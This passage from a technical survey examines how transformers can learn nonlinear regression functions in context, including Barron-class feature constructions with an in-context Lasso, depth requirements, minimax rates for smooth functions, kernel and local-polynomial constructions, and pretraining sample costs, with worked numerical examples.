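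They split f(g) into a linear part, a₁·g with a₁ = E[g·f(g)], and a remainder uncorrelated with g. In the limit of high dimension, the layer's error is the same as if the task were linear with coefficients a₁·w and the remainder were extra label noise. For f = sin, a₁ is 0.607, and the linear part has a mean square of 0.368 and the remainder 0.064. Even with exact labels, the layer therefore behaves as if the labels had noise of variance 0.064, and more demonstrations, sequences and tasks cannot bring its error below that level. For f(g) = g² − 1, the linear part is zero and demonstrations do not help. Letey and colleagues include Gaussian noise in the demonstrations, the targets and the test labels, and the variance of this noise adds to that of the remainder.

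*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two ways of adding the missing nonlinearity. One network computes fixed nonlinear features of each input before applying linear attention. The other applies linear attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a learned function of one variable.

The first network needs on the order of d^k demonstrations to recover the degree-k part of f, because there are about that many degree-k features to estimate. The second needs only on the order of d demonstrations for all degrees together. For d = 100 and a cubic part, ignoring constants, the first needs a million demonstrations and the second needs a hundred. The second needs fewer because its attention only has to estimate w·x_query, and the linear part of f is enough for that. The second network fails if f has no linear part, and its learned function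 fits only the one f that all the tasks share.

Gu and colleagues prove these orders of magnitude for unlimited pretraining data and tasks. Their more detailed error formulas come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and agree closely with their simulations. They add Gaussian noise to the pretraining prompts but not to the test prompts, so their test error includes the effect of noise on the trained weights, but not the effect of noisy examples in a user's prompt.

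*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) also lets f, an unknown polynomial, vary between tasks, and the labels match f only approximately. It proves that the error vanishes as demonstrations are added, which earlier work on such tasks had not done. However, the method updates the network's weights on the demonstrations at test time, so the guarantee does not cover prediction with a frozen model.

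Li, Duan and Liang (2025) prove, in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, that gradient descent trains one softmax attention layer to near-zero error on a much broader class of functions, which need only have bounded steepness and differ enough between some pairs of inputs. The labels have no noise, and every input comes from a fixed list of K well-separated vectors. The prompt must contain at least on the order of K³ demonstrations, so each vector almost certainly appears many times.

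During training, attention from the query concentrates on the demonstrations with the same input, first quickly and then more slowly. Steeper functions speed this up at first, because the labels of different inputs are easier to tell apart, but very steep ones need smaller training steps. At the end, the layer outputs the label that the prompt already gives for the query's input. This works for functions never seen in pretraining, and the shape of f hardly matters because the layer never has to estimate f at a new point. If the labels had independent noise, a layer with fully concentrated attention would average about N/K of them, giving an excess risk of about σ²K/N. The theorem does not show that training on noisy labels would lead to such a layer.

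## Can one transformer predict every function in a broad class?

Li and colleagues construct a single deep transformer by hand for a class of functions that may be nonlinear. Their guarantee holds for each function in the class separately, when the examples in the prompt have sub-Gaussian noise.

The network computes a fixed list of features φ₁, …, φ_m for every input, then uses the demonstrations to find their coefficients. This turns a nonlinear problem into linear regression on the features, which attention layers can solve by the methods described above. The main new step is to show that one list of features works for every function in the class. The number of features needed depends on the Barron parameter.

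### The Barron parameter

The Fourier transform writes a function f as a sum of waves. Let f̂(ω) be the height of the wave with frequency vector ω. The wave varies along the direction of ω, and it varies faster when the length |ω| is larger. Andrew Barron measured the complexity of f by ∫|ω|·|f̂(ω)|dω, which adds up each wave's height times its frequency. If this integral is at most C, n neurons in one hidden layer can approximate f on the unit ball with a mean squared error of about 4C²/n, according to the version of Barron's theorem in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). For C = 1, 400 neurons reduce the error to about 0.01, whatever the dimension of the input.

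Barron's theorem lets the neurons depend on f. To share features across a class F, Li and colleagues use a stricter measure:

C_F = sup_f |f(0)| + ∫ |ω|·sup_f |f̂(ω)| dω,

where both suprema run over all f in F. At each frequency, this takes the tallest wave that any function in the class has there, multiplies its height by |ω|, and adds up the results. The other term is the largest value that any function takes at zero. Because the supremum is inside the integral, C_F can be large even if every single function has a small integral of its own.

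For the class of linear functions w·x with |w| = 1 on the unit ball, C_F is at most about 1.25·√d, and no choice of waves brings it below √d. A single linear function has parameter 1, because for small δ, w·x is almost equal to sin(δw·x)/δ, a wave of frequency δ and height 1/δ. Different functions need waves in different directions, but they can share waves if we write w·x as about 1.25·√d times the average of sign(w·u)·(u·x) over random unit vectors u. Changing w then changes only the signs of the waves, not their heights, which gives the upper bound.

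For two-layer networks, C_F depends on which weights vary within the class. A hidden unit sin(w·x) with output weight a contributes |a|·|w|. If all the functions share the same 100 hidden units with |w| = 1, and only the output weights vary between −1/100 and 1/100, then C_F is at most 1. If instead each function is a single unit sin(w·x)/|w|, with every coordinate of w equal to 1 or 2, each function still has parameter 1. But the class has 2^d functions, all at different frequencies, so the formula adds their contributions to get 2^d, which is more than a million for d = 20.

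### The theorem and the sizes it requires

For a transformer with m features and L layers, the theorem bounds the squared error, averaged over the query, by a constant times

(√(log N/N) + m/L)·C_F·(C_F + σ) + C_F²·log|N_ε|/m.

(The paper writes n for m.) The bound holds for each f in the class with probability at least 1 − O(N⁻¹⁰) over the demonstrations. Its parts have different causes:

- √(log N/N) is the statistical error from having only N noisy demonstrations.
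- m/L is the optimisation error from having only L layers to fit m coefficients.
- log|N_ε|/m is the approximation error from having only m features. The covering number |N_ε| is the length of a list that contains a function within a small distance ε of every function in the class.

Suppose C_F = σ = 1 and log|N_ε| = 50, and we want each term to be at most 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms of N, the approximation term is 50/m, so we need m = 500 features. The statistical term is 2/√N, so we need N = 400 demonstrations. With 500 features, the optimisation term is 1,000/L, so we need L = 10,000 layers.

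A value of 50 for log|N_ε| is realistic for a small class. For ten-dimensional linear functions with |w| ≤ 1, log|N_ε| is at most 10·log(1 + 2/ε), which is 53 for ε = 0.01. Their C_F is about 4 instead of 1, which increases all three sizes considerably.

| C_F | σ | Error allowed per part | Features | Demonstrations | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 500 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 500 | 100 | 5,000 |
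| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 1,600,000 |

Without noise, this bound still requires 100 demonstrations, down from 400, because random inputs may fail to distinguish two functions even when the labels are exact.

### One list of features for the whole class

The proof first breaks the waves into simpler pieces. A wave with frequency vector ω depends on x only through u = ω·x/|ω|, which lies between −1 and 1 on the unit ball. The wave rises and falls as u increases, and we can build it from many small steps, each of which is 0 below some threshold t and 1 above it. A wave of height h changes by at most h·|ω| per unit of u, so the sizes of its steps add up to at most 2h·|ω|. Li and colleagues use steep logistic curves in place of exact steps.

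The features come from a random draw:

1. Choose a frequency vector ω_j with probability proportional to |ω|·sup_f |f̂(ω)|, and a threshold t_j uniformly between −1 and 1. The pair defines the feature φ_j. Repeat this m times.
2. For a particular f, give each feature the coefficient that makes the expected sum equal to f. This coefficient is at most 2C_F/m in size, because the draw favours the frequencies where some function in the class has a tall wave.
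3. At any fixed x, the sum then has mean f(x) and variance at most 4C_F²/m. (A constant feature supplies the starting height.)

The supremum has to be inside the integral because the distribution in step 1 is the same for every f. If the distribution were matched to the waves of one function, another function might require very large coefficients on rarely drawn features.

A random list of features works for any one function with high probability, but the network needs a single list that works for all of them. A union bound over the |N_ε| functions on the covering list multiplies the squared error by log|N_ε|, which gives the approximation term in the theorem. A random draw then works for all of them with positive probability, so at least one suitable list exists, and the construction writes it into the weights.

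The absolute values of each function's coefficients add up to at most about 2C_F, however many features there are. The coefficients need not be sparse, since all m may be non-zero.

### Finding the coefficients with the Lasso

The network estimates the coefficients by minimising

(1/N)·Σ_i (y_i − Σ_j ρ_j·φ_j(x_i))² + λ·Σ_j |ρ_j|.

This is the Lasso from earlier sections. Suppose for simplicity that some coefficients ρ*_j reproduce f exactly. The earlier noise bound limits the largest average product of the noise and a feature, max_j |G_j|. If λ is four times that limit, comparing the Lasso solution ρ̂ with ρ* gives

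(mean squared error in f on the demonstrations) + (λ/2)·Σ|ρ̂_j| ≤ (3λ/2)·Σ|ρ*_j|.

The inequality bounds the error on the demonstrations by a multiple of λ·C_F. The product C_F·σ appears in the theorem because λ is of order σ·√(log N/N). The inequality also implies that the estimated coefficients add up to at most three times the true total.

This limit on the total lets the proof use the error on the demonstrations to bound the error on a new query. For bounded features, the average of φ_j·φ_k over the demonstrations is within about √(log N/N) of its expected value, for all pairs j and k at once. The average squared error on the demonstrations therefore differs from the expected squared error on a new query by at most that amount times (Σ|ρ̂_j − ρ*_j|)², which is of order C_F². This bound on the difference does not involve the noise, so it remains when σ = 0.

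The constants matter in practice. With 500 features, σ = 1, Σ|ρ*_j| = 1 and a 99 percent guarantee, the inequality bounds the error on the demonstrations by 6·√(23/N). This bound falls to 0.1 only at about 83,000 demonstrations, about 200 times the 400 in the table.

### From the Lasso to layers

As in the simpler Lasso constructions, the layers alternate gradient steps with soft-thresholding, a method known as proximal gradient descent.

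The logistic function in Li and colleagues' attention is nonlinear, but near zero it is almost the straight line 1/2 + t/4. The difference between the outputs of two heads with scores t and −t is therefore almost t/2, so together the heads can pass on a residual almost unchanged, up to a constant factor. For t = 0.1, the difference is 0.04996, compared with 0.05 for the straight line. Scaling the residuals down enough before attention and scaling the result back up afterwards makes the error as small as desired.

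The depth term m/L comes from the step size. With m features of size up to 1, the squared error can curve up to m times as sharply as with one feature, so a safe step is of order 1/m. With this step size, the standard bound on the gap remaining after L steps is of order m·|ρ|²/L, where |ρ| is the length of the coefficient vector. Since |ρ| ≤ 2C_F, the gap is at most of order m·C_F²/L.

Earlier work treats transformers as imitating optimisation algorithms, but Li and colleagues argue that their own guarantees do not depend on how well such an algorithm performs. This is true only of the features, which are not limited to linear functions. The rest of the construction still imitates an algorithm for a convex problem, and the example needs 10,000 layers because that algorithm converges slowly.

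### Is so much depth necessary?

A better algorithm would need fewer layers. Proximal gradient descent has an error proportional to 1/L in general, but Nesterov's accelerated version achieves 1/L², according to *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019). Replacing m/L with m/L² in the worked example reduces the depth from 10,000 layers to about 100. Acceleration requires the previous estimate, which a transformer could store in extra rows.

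The factor m also seems avoidable without acceleration. The standard convergence bound compares the result of L steps with any coefficient vector, not only the Lasso solution, so we can use the coefficients from the random draw. There are m of them, each at most 2C_F/m in size, so their squared length is at most 4C_F²/m instead of 4C_F². The constant feature needs several copies so that its coefficient is spread out too. The 1/m cancels the m from the step size, leaving a gap of order C_F²/L. By this calculation, about 20 layers would be enough in the example, with λ adjusted to match and constants again ignored.

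Another way to save layers is to tune each step to the kind of problem the network will be given. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* reports that learned versions of soft-thresholding, known as LISTA, give better solutions than the standard algorithm after the same number of steps. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) constructs a decoder-based transformer that runs an algorithm of this type on linear functions with few non-zero coefficients. Its analysis does not apply directly to Li and colleagues' features, because the coefficients on those features are spread over the whole list.

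### Is 1/√N a slow rate?

For small classes, the theorem's bound is loose when there are many demonstrations. Choosing the function on the covering list that best fits the demonstrations would give an excess risk of order (C_F² + σ²)·log|N_ε|/N, apart from the small distance ε. In the worked example this is 100/N, while the theorem's statistical term is 2/√N. Both equal 0.04 at 2,500 demonstrations, but at 40,000 the first is 0.0025 and the second is 0.01.

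The difference is larger for the ten-dimensional linear class. With σ = 1, least squares has an excess risk of about 10/N, so it reaches 0.1 with around 100 demonstrations, while the theorem requires 40,000. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit ball, predicting zero every time has an error of only 0.083. The theorem also covers input distributions where predicting zero does much worse, but its bound for this class is clearly far from the best possible.

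For richer classes, 1/√N is much closer to the best possible rate, because the covering list gets longer as ε shrinks. If log|N_ε| grows like 1/ε², the total error of the list method is about ε² + 1/(ε²·N). This is smallest when ε² = 1/√N, which again gives an error of order 1/√N. For the full class of functions with a bounded Barron integral, log|N_ε| grows almost this fast when the inputs have many dimensions. The next section covers the rates for classes of smooth functions.

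### How broad can the class be?

The theorem applies to any class with a finite C_F, but its bound is useful only if C_F is moderate. That requirement excludes the full class of functions whose individual Barron integral is at most 1. Neural networks can approximate every function in this class at a rate that does not depend on the dimension, because they can choose new neurons for each function. *Lᵖ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (2022) notes, citing Barron, that any linear method, which combines features fixed in advance, suffers from the curse of dimensionality on the same class. That is, the number of features needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension.

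Li and colleagues' features are a list of this kind. The Lasso sets the weight on each feature, but every prediction is a linear combination of the same m features. Their theorem is consistent with Barron's result because C_F can grow exponentially in d, as it does for the 2^d waves above. The features are universal only for a class of functions that mostly share their important frequencies.

*Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly shows that kernel methods, which are also linear in features that do not depend on the target, suffer from the curse of dimensionality on Barron functions, while shallow neural networks with adaptive neurons do not. In the random draw above, every function in the class is an average of features from one distribution, with bounded coefficients, and kernel methods can fit functions of this form. The construction therefore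 shows that a transformer can do about as well as a good kernel method on such a class, but it does not let the network choose new features for each prompt. Transformers in general may have this advantage over kernel methods, since their layers can make features depend on the demonstrations.

### What the weights have to contain

The network's weights depend on the function class and the distribution of the inputs, which affect the feature list. They also depend on the noise level σ and the number of demonstrations N, which affect the penalty λ in the soft-thresholding layers. They do not depend on f, so the theorem gives one transformer for all functions in the class at a given σ and N. Changing σ or N generally requires different weights.

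This matters when the network receives a longer prompt than it was built for. Suppose the only feature is the constant 1 and its true coefficient is 1. As the number of demonstrations grows, the Lasso estimate approaches 1 − λ/2 rather than 1. With λ = 0.2, the squared error levels off at 0.01. A network built for a longer prompt would have a smaller λ, so its error would level off at a lower value. Similarly, the linear attention layer trained on short prompts keeps shrinking its estimate when it receives longer ones.

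### A faster rate for sparse functions

*Transformers with Signatures* (Cheng, Guo and Hambly, 2026) uses the same combination of fixed features and in-context Lasso, but assumes that each function needs only a few of the features. The inputs are paths, such as the price of a share over time, and each label depends on the whole path. The features come from the path's signature, a collection of integrals along the path. For a path with coordinates u and v, these include the net changes in u and v, the integral ∫u dv, and integrals of such integrals. With time as an additional coordinate, they also capture quantities such as the average price.

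Linear combinations of signature features can approximate any continuous function on a compact set of paths. The number of features grows quickly: after removing redundant ones, a path with d coordinates has P = (d + 1)^M features up to level M, or 625 for d = M = 4. If f is exactly a combination of s features, the noise is not negligible and the network imitates the Lasso closely enough, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times

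σ²·s·log(PN)/N.

For σ = 1, s = 5 and P = 625, ignoring the constant, this is 0.067 with 1,000 demonstrations and 0.0078 with 10,000. The error falls by a factor of more than eight, whereas at a rate of 1/√N it would fall by a factor of about three.

The improvement needs restricted strong convexity, which means that a large error in the coefficients always causes a noticeable error in the predictions, at least when most of the coefficient error lies in the s relevant features. The sum of the absolute coefficient errors is then at most a constant times √s times the root mean squared prediction error. The Lasso argument bounds the mean squared prediction error by λ times that sum. Dividing both sides by the root mean squared error and squaring gives a bound of order λ²·s. Since λ is of order σ·√(log(PN)/N), this bound is of order σ²·s·log(PN)/N, with 1/N in place of 1/√N.

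This argument does not improve Li and colleagues' theorem in general. The theorem allows coefficients that use all m features, and with s = m = 500 and 400 demonstrations, the bound is above 1. Restricted strong convexity may also fail, because many of the random steps resemble one another, so very different coefficients can produce almost the same predictions.

Cheng and colleagues also replace logistic attention with the causal softmax attention of GPT-style models. Softmax weights must add up to one, while a gradient step needs weights proportional to the residuals, which may be negative. To get around this, they use two heads and add a column of zeros at the start of the prompt.

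1. If r_i is the residual of demonstration i under the current coefficients, the two heads give it scores of −A + τ·r_i and −A − τ·r_i. The column of zeros has a score of 0.
2. For large A, the column of zeros receives almost all of the weight, so the denominator of the softmax is close to 1. The demonstrations have weights close to exp(−A ± τ·r_i).
3. The value matrices multiply by exp(A) and give the heads opposite signs. After division by 2τ, demonstration i contributes (exp(τ·r_i) − exp(−τ·r_i))/(2τ) times its features, which is close to r_i times its features when τ is small.

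With r_i = 1 and τ = 0.1, the factor in the last step is 1.0017 instead of 1. The feed-forward layer then applies soft-thresholding exactly and keeps every coefficient within a fixed range. Each layer needs only two heads and a feed-forward width of 4P + 1. Depth remains a weakness because the number of layers grows like e⁻³, where e² is the network's own contribution to the squared error. Reducing this contribution from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the depth by about 32.

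The demonstrations can be successive pieces of one long path, so they need not be independent. For each piece, the noise must be sub-Gaussian given the earlier noise and all the paths up to that point. The average products of features must also settle near their expected values. Cheng and colleagues prove this for several standard random processes. For fractional Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, which can have very long memory, the required number of demonstrations depends on the Hurst parameter H. If 1,000 demonstrations are enough at H = 0.5, the condition requires about a million at H = 0.75, ignoring constants.

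Like Li and colleagues' network, this one has weights that depend on N and λ. Its value matrices divide by N, and its feed-forward layers use a threshold proportional to λ.

### What training would have to find

Li and colleagues' theory does not cover training, so it does not show that pretraining would produce their features or the layers that fit the coefficients.

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* takes a step from existence towards training for another class of functions. It first constructs a transformer whose expected squared error, for every function in the class, is at most of order

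ε² + ε⁻⁴·(log(1/ε))³/N.

Here ε is the accuracy of the approximation, which the designer can choose. A smaller ε improves the approximation but leaves more to estimate from the prompt. The best ε is about N^(−1/6), so the error falls like N^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

An error bound that holds for every function also holds on average over any distribution of pretraining tasks. The best network of the same size has an average error at least as low as the constructed one's, so it also satisfies the bound. Limiting the outputs to the known range of the functions cannot raise the error and makes the loss easier to control. A bound on the covering number of the class of networks then extends the guarantee to the network that fits the pretraining data best. Like the guarantee in *Transformers as Statisticians*, this one assumes that training finds a network with nearly the lowest possible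 pretraining loss.

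## How fast does the error fall for smooth functions?

Li and colleagues' bound falls as 1/√N for any class of functions with a finite Barron parameter. Statisticians more often describe a class by how smooth its functions are, and the best possible rate then depends on the smoothness and the number of input variables.

### Smoothness and the minimax rate

For α between 0 and 1, a function f is α-smooth (or α-Hölder) if some constant C satisfies

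|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C·|x − x′|^α for all x and x′.

With α = 1, the inequality limits the slope. With α = 1/2, it also allows steeper changes, such as those of √x near zero. For α > 1, the function must have k derivatives, where k is the largest whole number below α, and the kth derivatives must satisfy the inequality with exponent α − k. With α = 2, for example, the slope may change by at most C per unit of distance.

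For the class of α-smooth functions on the cube [0, 1]^d, with a common C and a common bound on their values, the minimax rate of the excess risk is

N^(−2α/(2α+d)).

When α ≤ 1, the exponent can be derived from a simple method that predicts at the query by averaging the labels of all demonstrations within distance h. The function changes by at most C·h^α within that distance, which contributes a squared error of order h^(2α). About N·h^d demonstrations lie that close, so the noise in their average has variance of order σ²/(N·h^d). The two errors balance when h^(2α+d) = σ²/N, and the total is then of order (σ²/N)^(2α/(2α+d)).

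No method can improve on this rate. A function in the class can be zero except for a bump of width h and height of order h^α, the tallest that the class allows. About N·h^d demonstrations fall on the bump, which shifts their labels by at most its height. If N·h^d·h^(2α) is well below σ², the noise hides these shifts, and no method can reliably detect the bump. A function can have such bumps across the whole cube, with each one either present or absent, so the error for some function is at least of order h^(2α). The largest h at which the bumps are undetectable is the same as the earlier h, up to a constant, so this lower bound matches the rate.

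Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 10^(1 + d/(2α)) times as many demonstrations:

| Smoothness | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 8 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 32 | 100 | 100,000 | 10¹¹ |
| α = 2 | 18 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| α = 4 | 13 | 18 | 100 | 3,200 |

For least squares on linear functions, the factor is 10 in any dimension. The Barron bound's 1/√N rate corresponds to α = d/2.

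Much faster rates are possible with exact labels. The nearest demonstration typically lies at a distance of order N^(−1/d) from the query, so for α ≤ 1 copying its label gives a squared error of order N^(−2α/d). When α = 1 and d = 2, this error is of order 1/N, compared with 1/√N for noisy labels. Several of the papers below assume exact labels but compare their results with the noisy rate.

### Fixed features, with coefficients from the prompt

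Kim and colleagues use a deep feed-forward network to compute m features φ(x) of each input, followed by one linear attention layer. The prediction is

ŷ = (1/N)·Σ y_i·φ(x_i)ᵀ·A·φ(x_query),

which is a single gradient step from zero on the features. The features are approximate B-splines, smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces and arranged on grids. Coarse grids capture the overall shape of a function, and finer ones add detail. With m features the finest grid has cells of width about m^(−1/d), so the detail it misses has a squared size of order m^(−2α/d).

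If pretraining finds the best weights for its T sequences, the excess risk is at most a constant times

m^(−2α/d) + m·log m/N + m²·log m/T.

The second term is the error from estimating m coefficients with N demonstrations, and the third comes from finite pretraining. The best m is about N^(d/(2α+d)), which gives the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. For α = 2, d = 2 and N = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best m is 10 features, and the first two terms are both 0.01. Making the third term equally small takes 10,000 pretraining sequences.

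The third term contains m² because the attention matrix A has m² entries. The feature network alone would contribute only about m·log m, so Kim and colleagues suggest that low-rank attention matrices could reduce the number of sequences needed. As with the linear attention layer described earlier, the second term would remain even if the labels were exact.

The theorem covers Besov spaces, which include the α-smooth classes for non-integer α and functions that are rougher in some places than in others. A parameter p controls how concentrated the roughness may be, and the result requires p ≥ 2. For p < 2, a function can be smooth except for a few sharp local changes. Any fixed list of m features then leaves an unsquared error of order at least m^(−α/d + 1/p − 1/2) for some function. With α = 2, d = 1 and p = 1, balancing the squared error against m/N gives a rate of N^(−3/4), which is slower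 than the minimax rate of N^(−4/5).

The argument for this limit applies only to predictions built from a short fixed list of functions, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a limit of in-context learning in general, because the weights cannot change at test time. Wavelet thresholding, a classical method, avoids the limit by starting from a much longer fixed list and discarding the coefficients that the data do not support. The Lasso constructions show that transformer layers can also carry out this kind of thresholding.

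*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* computes the features with attention instead of a deep feed-forward network. Its attention layers multiply entries of the prompt matrix to compute the powers 1, x, x², and so on exactly. According to a comparison in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, if every function in the class is within δ of a polynomial of a fixed degree, the error is of order 1/N + δ² + √(N/T), up to logarithmic factors. For such a class, the error falls as fast as for linear functions until it reaches order δ².

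### Softmax attention as a weighted average

Suppose that the attention score of demonstration i is −|x_i − x_query|²/h². After the softmax, the layer outputs

ŷ = Σ y_i·exp(−|x_i − x_query|²/h²) / Σ exp(−|x_i − x_query|²/h²).

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average that dates from 1964. The weight function is called the kernel. Here it is Gaussian, and the bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer that computes this estimator exactly.

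For example, suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their labels are 1.2, 1.6 and 3.0, and the query is 0.2. With bandwidth h = 0.1, the third demonstration gets almost no weight and the prediction is 1.40. With h = 0.3, the third demonstration gets 9 percent of the weight and the prediction rises to 1.54. A larger bandwidth averages out more noise but includes labels from inputs where the function has different values.

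Attention scores are inner products, and the estimator needs distances. The two are related by

|x_i − x_query|² = |x_i|² − 2·x_i·x_query + |x_query|².

The last term is the same for every demonstration, so it cancels in the softmax. If all the inputs have the same length, the first term cancels too, and a single layer with scores 2·x_i·x_query/h² is enough. For general inputs, Shen and colleagues use four earlier layers, with a number of attention heads proportional to N, to compute the distances.

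For α ≤ 1 and the network with the smallest pretraining loss, their bound is of order

N^(−2α/(2α+d))·(log N)^(1+3d/2) + N·√(log(NT)/T).

A weighted average treats the function as nearly constant around the query, so the theorem gives no faster rate for α above 1. The logarithmic factors are also large. Ignoring constants, the first term for α = 1 and d = 2 is (log N)⁴/√N, which stays above 1 until N reaches about 2 × 10¹¹.

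Shen and colleagues assume that the labels have no noise. The rate is not the best possible in that setting, because copying the nearest example's label would make the error fall faster. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* extends the construction to labels with Gaussian noise, for which the rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

To see whether training produces such a kernel, Shen and colleagues trained transformers on random functions on a sphere, each a combination of ten fixed waves. They compared the attention scores in the last layer with a Gaussian kernel on 5,000 test prompts. The average correlation was 0.86 with four demonstrations, 0.75 with eight, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. A high correlation across only four points is weak evidence of a kernel. With 16 or more exact labels, a least squares fit could recover all ten coefficients,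 so a network that predicts well should be doing more than local averaging. The falling correlation is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

### Local polynomials in about log N layers

Ching and colleagues reach the minimax rate for every α > 0, without an extra logarithmic factor. Their transformer approximates a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial to the demonstrations near the query instead of averaging them.

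Write u_i = (x_i − x_query)/h for the scaled position of demonstration i. Let P(u) list all products of the coordinates of u up to degree p, starting with the constant 1. The estimator chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ K(u_i)·(y_i − w·P(u_i))²,

where K(u) is the square of 1 − |u₁| − … − |u_d|, or zero if that expression is negative. At the query u = 0, so every product except the constant vanishes, and the prediction is the first coefficient. Ching and colleagues set p to α rounded up, and h to N^(−1/(2α+d)).

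Fitting a slope removes an error that averaging leaves. Suppose f(x) = x, the query is 0, and the demonstrations are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with exact labels. With h = 0.4, the weighted average of the labels is 0.14. A local line passes through all three points and correctly predicts 0. Higher-degree terms remove the error from curvature in the same way, which is how the method benefits from larger α.

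The transformer carries out the fit in three stages.

1. Three layers compute the positions u_i and the square roots of the weights. Ching and colleagues chose K so that its square root is piecewise linear, which feed-forward layers can compute exactly.
2. About log N layers multiply the coordinates to form P(u_i), then multiply these products and the labels by the square roots of the weights. A feed-forward network can approximate a product with an error that falls by a constant factor per layer, so about log N layers make the error smaller than any chosen power of 1/N.
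3. About log N attention layers each take one gradient step on the weighted least squares problem. The network then reads off the first coefficient and clips it to the known range of the functions.

The third stage works because the least squares problem stays well conditioned as N grows. The window shrinks, but dividing by h rescales it to a fixed size, and the number of demonstrations inside it still grows like N^(2α/(2α+d)). If the input density is bounded above and away from zero, the eigenvalues of the scaled least squares matrix stay between two positive constants with probability close to 1. Each gradient step then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so about log N steps reduce it to order 1/N.

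Li and colleagues' construction needs far more layers because it uses more features as the target error shrinks, while the local polynomial has the same number of coefficients at every target error (45 for α = 2 and d = 8).

The layer widths do not depend on N either. For α = 2 and d = 8, each column of the prompt matrix holds 111 numbers and the feed-forward layers have 4,416 hidden units. All columns share the same weights, so the total number of parameters grows with N only because the depth does, and it is of order log N. The weight values still depend on N because h does.

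The construction uses linear attention, but the two-head trick described earlier extends it to attention that replaces negative scores with zero. For softmax attention, Ching and colleagues obtain a similar result with about (log N)² layers.

### How the risk splits

For the pretrained network, Ching and colleagues bound the expected excess risk by the sum of three terms:

- twice the excess risk of the local polynomial estimator, which is of order N^(−2α/(2α+d)),
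- twice the error that the constructed transformer adds in imitating it, which is of order 1/N,
- a pretraining error of order ((log N)³ + log N·log T)/T.

If we ignore constants, the first two terms are of order 0.01 and 0.001 when α = 2, d = 2 and N = 1,000. With 33,000 pretraining sequences, the third is about 0.012. The imitation error is always smaller than the estimator's own error, so imitating the estimator more exactly would hardly help.

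The pretraining error depends on the covering number of the class of networks. The class can be covered by rounding each weight to a grid fine enough that no output changes much. A rounding error can grow by a power of N in each of the roughly log N layers, so the logarithm of the number of grid points per weight is of order (log N)². There are about log N weights, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order (log N)³.

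The bound for the constructed transformer holds for every function in the class, while the bound for the pretrained network holds only on average over the pretraining distribution.

### What the three approaches cost

The table compares how many parameters and pretraining sequences each theorem requires. The last column takes α = 1, d = 2 and N = 1,000,000, and includes the logarithms but not the constants.

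| Work | Smoothness | Labels | Parameters, in order of magnitude | Pretraining sequences, in order of magnitude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | α > d/p, with p ≥ 2 | noisy | N^(2d/(2α+d)) | N^((2α+2d)/(2α+d))·log N | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Shen and colleagues | α ≤ 1 | exact | N | N^(2+4α/(2α+d))·log N | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ching and colleagues | any α > 0 | noisy | log N | N^(2α/(2α+d))·(log N)³ | 2.6 × 10⁶ |

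Ching and colleagues give lower figures for the two earlier papers. For Kim and colleagues, they count N^(d/(2α+d)) parameters, which is the number of features and leaves out the entries of the attention matrix. For Shen and colleagues, they give N times fewer sequences than that paper's own bound implies.

The cubed logarithm makes the advantage over Kim and colleagues' network smaller for short prompts. With α = 2, d = 2 and N = 1,000, the formulas give 33,000 sequences for Ching and colleagues and 69,000 for Kim and colleagues.

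Like the earlier guarantees for pretrained networks, these counts assume that training finds a network with nearly the smallest possible pretraining loss. Kim and colleagues and Shen and colleagues state their theorems for the exact minimiser. Ching and colleagues also allow any network whose loss is within order N^(−2α/(2α+d)) of the minimum. This tolerance is a constant times 0.01 in the example with N = 1,000, and it shrinks as prompts get longer. Nobody has proved that gradient-based training reaches this accuracy for these networks.

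### A small simulation

Ching and colleagues tested a transformer on random functions of three inputs with α = 3. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and prompts contained 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 demonstrations. The transformer had 12 layers of linear attention, each followed by a feed-forward layer, and about 8.7 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps, each with 40 new functions and 16 sequences per function.

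They compared the transformer with a local cubic fit on 100,000 new functions at each prompt length. A cubic in three variables has 20 coefficients, and the shortest prompts have fewer demonstrations than that, so they added a ridge penalty to the fit. They chose the penalty and the bandwidth for each task by cross-validation. Both methods' errors fell similarly as N grew, and the transformer's error was lower.

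This result is consistent with the optimality of local polynomials, which concerns the rate for the worst function in the class. The transformer was trained on two million functions from the test distribution and could learn which ones were likely, while the cubic fit used only the demonstrations. The result is also a weak test of the rate. With the theoretical exponent of 2/3, the error should fall by 43 percent between 15 and 35 demonstrations, compared with 35 percent at a rate of 1/√N. The noise was so small that most of the error must have come from having few demonstrations rather than from noisy labels.

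### Structure that tasks share

The minimax rate is slow in high dimensions because it covers functions that can vary in every direction. If the inputs lie on a d-dimensional curved surface inside a D-dimensional space, Shen and colleagues' rate depends on d rather than D. With α = 1, d = 2 and D = 20, cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10¹¹ times as many. The bound's pretraining term still contains a factor of D³, and its constants can grow like d^(d/2).

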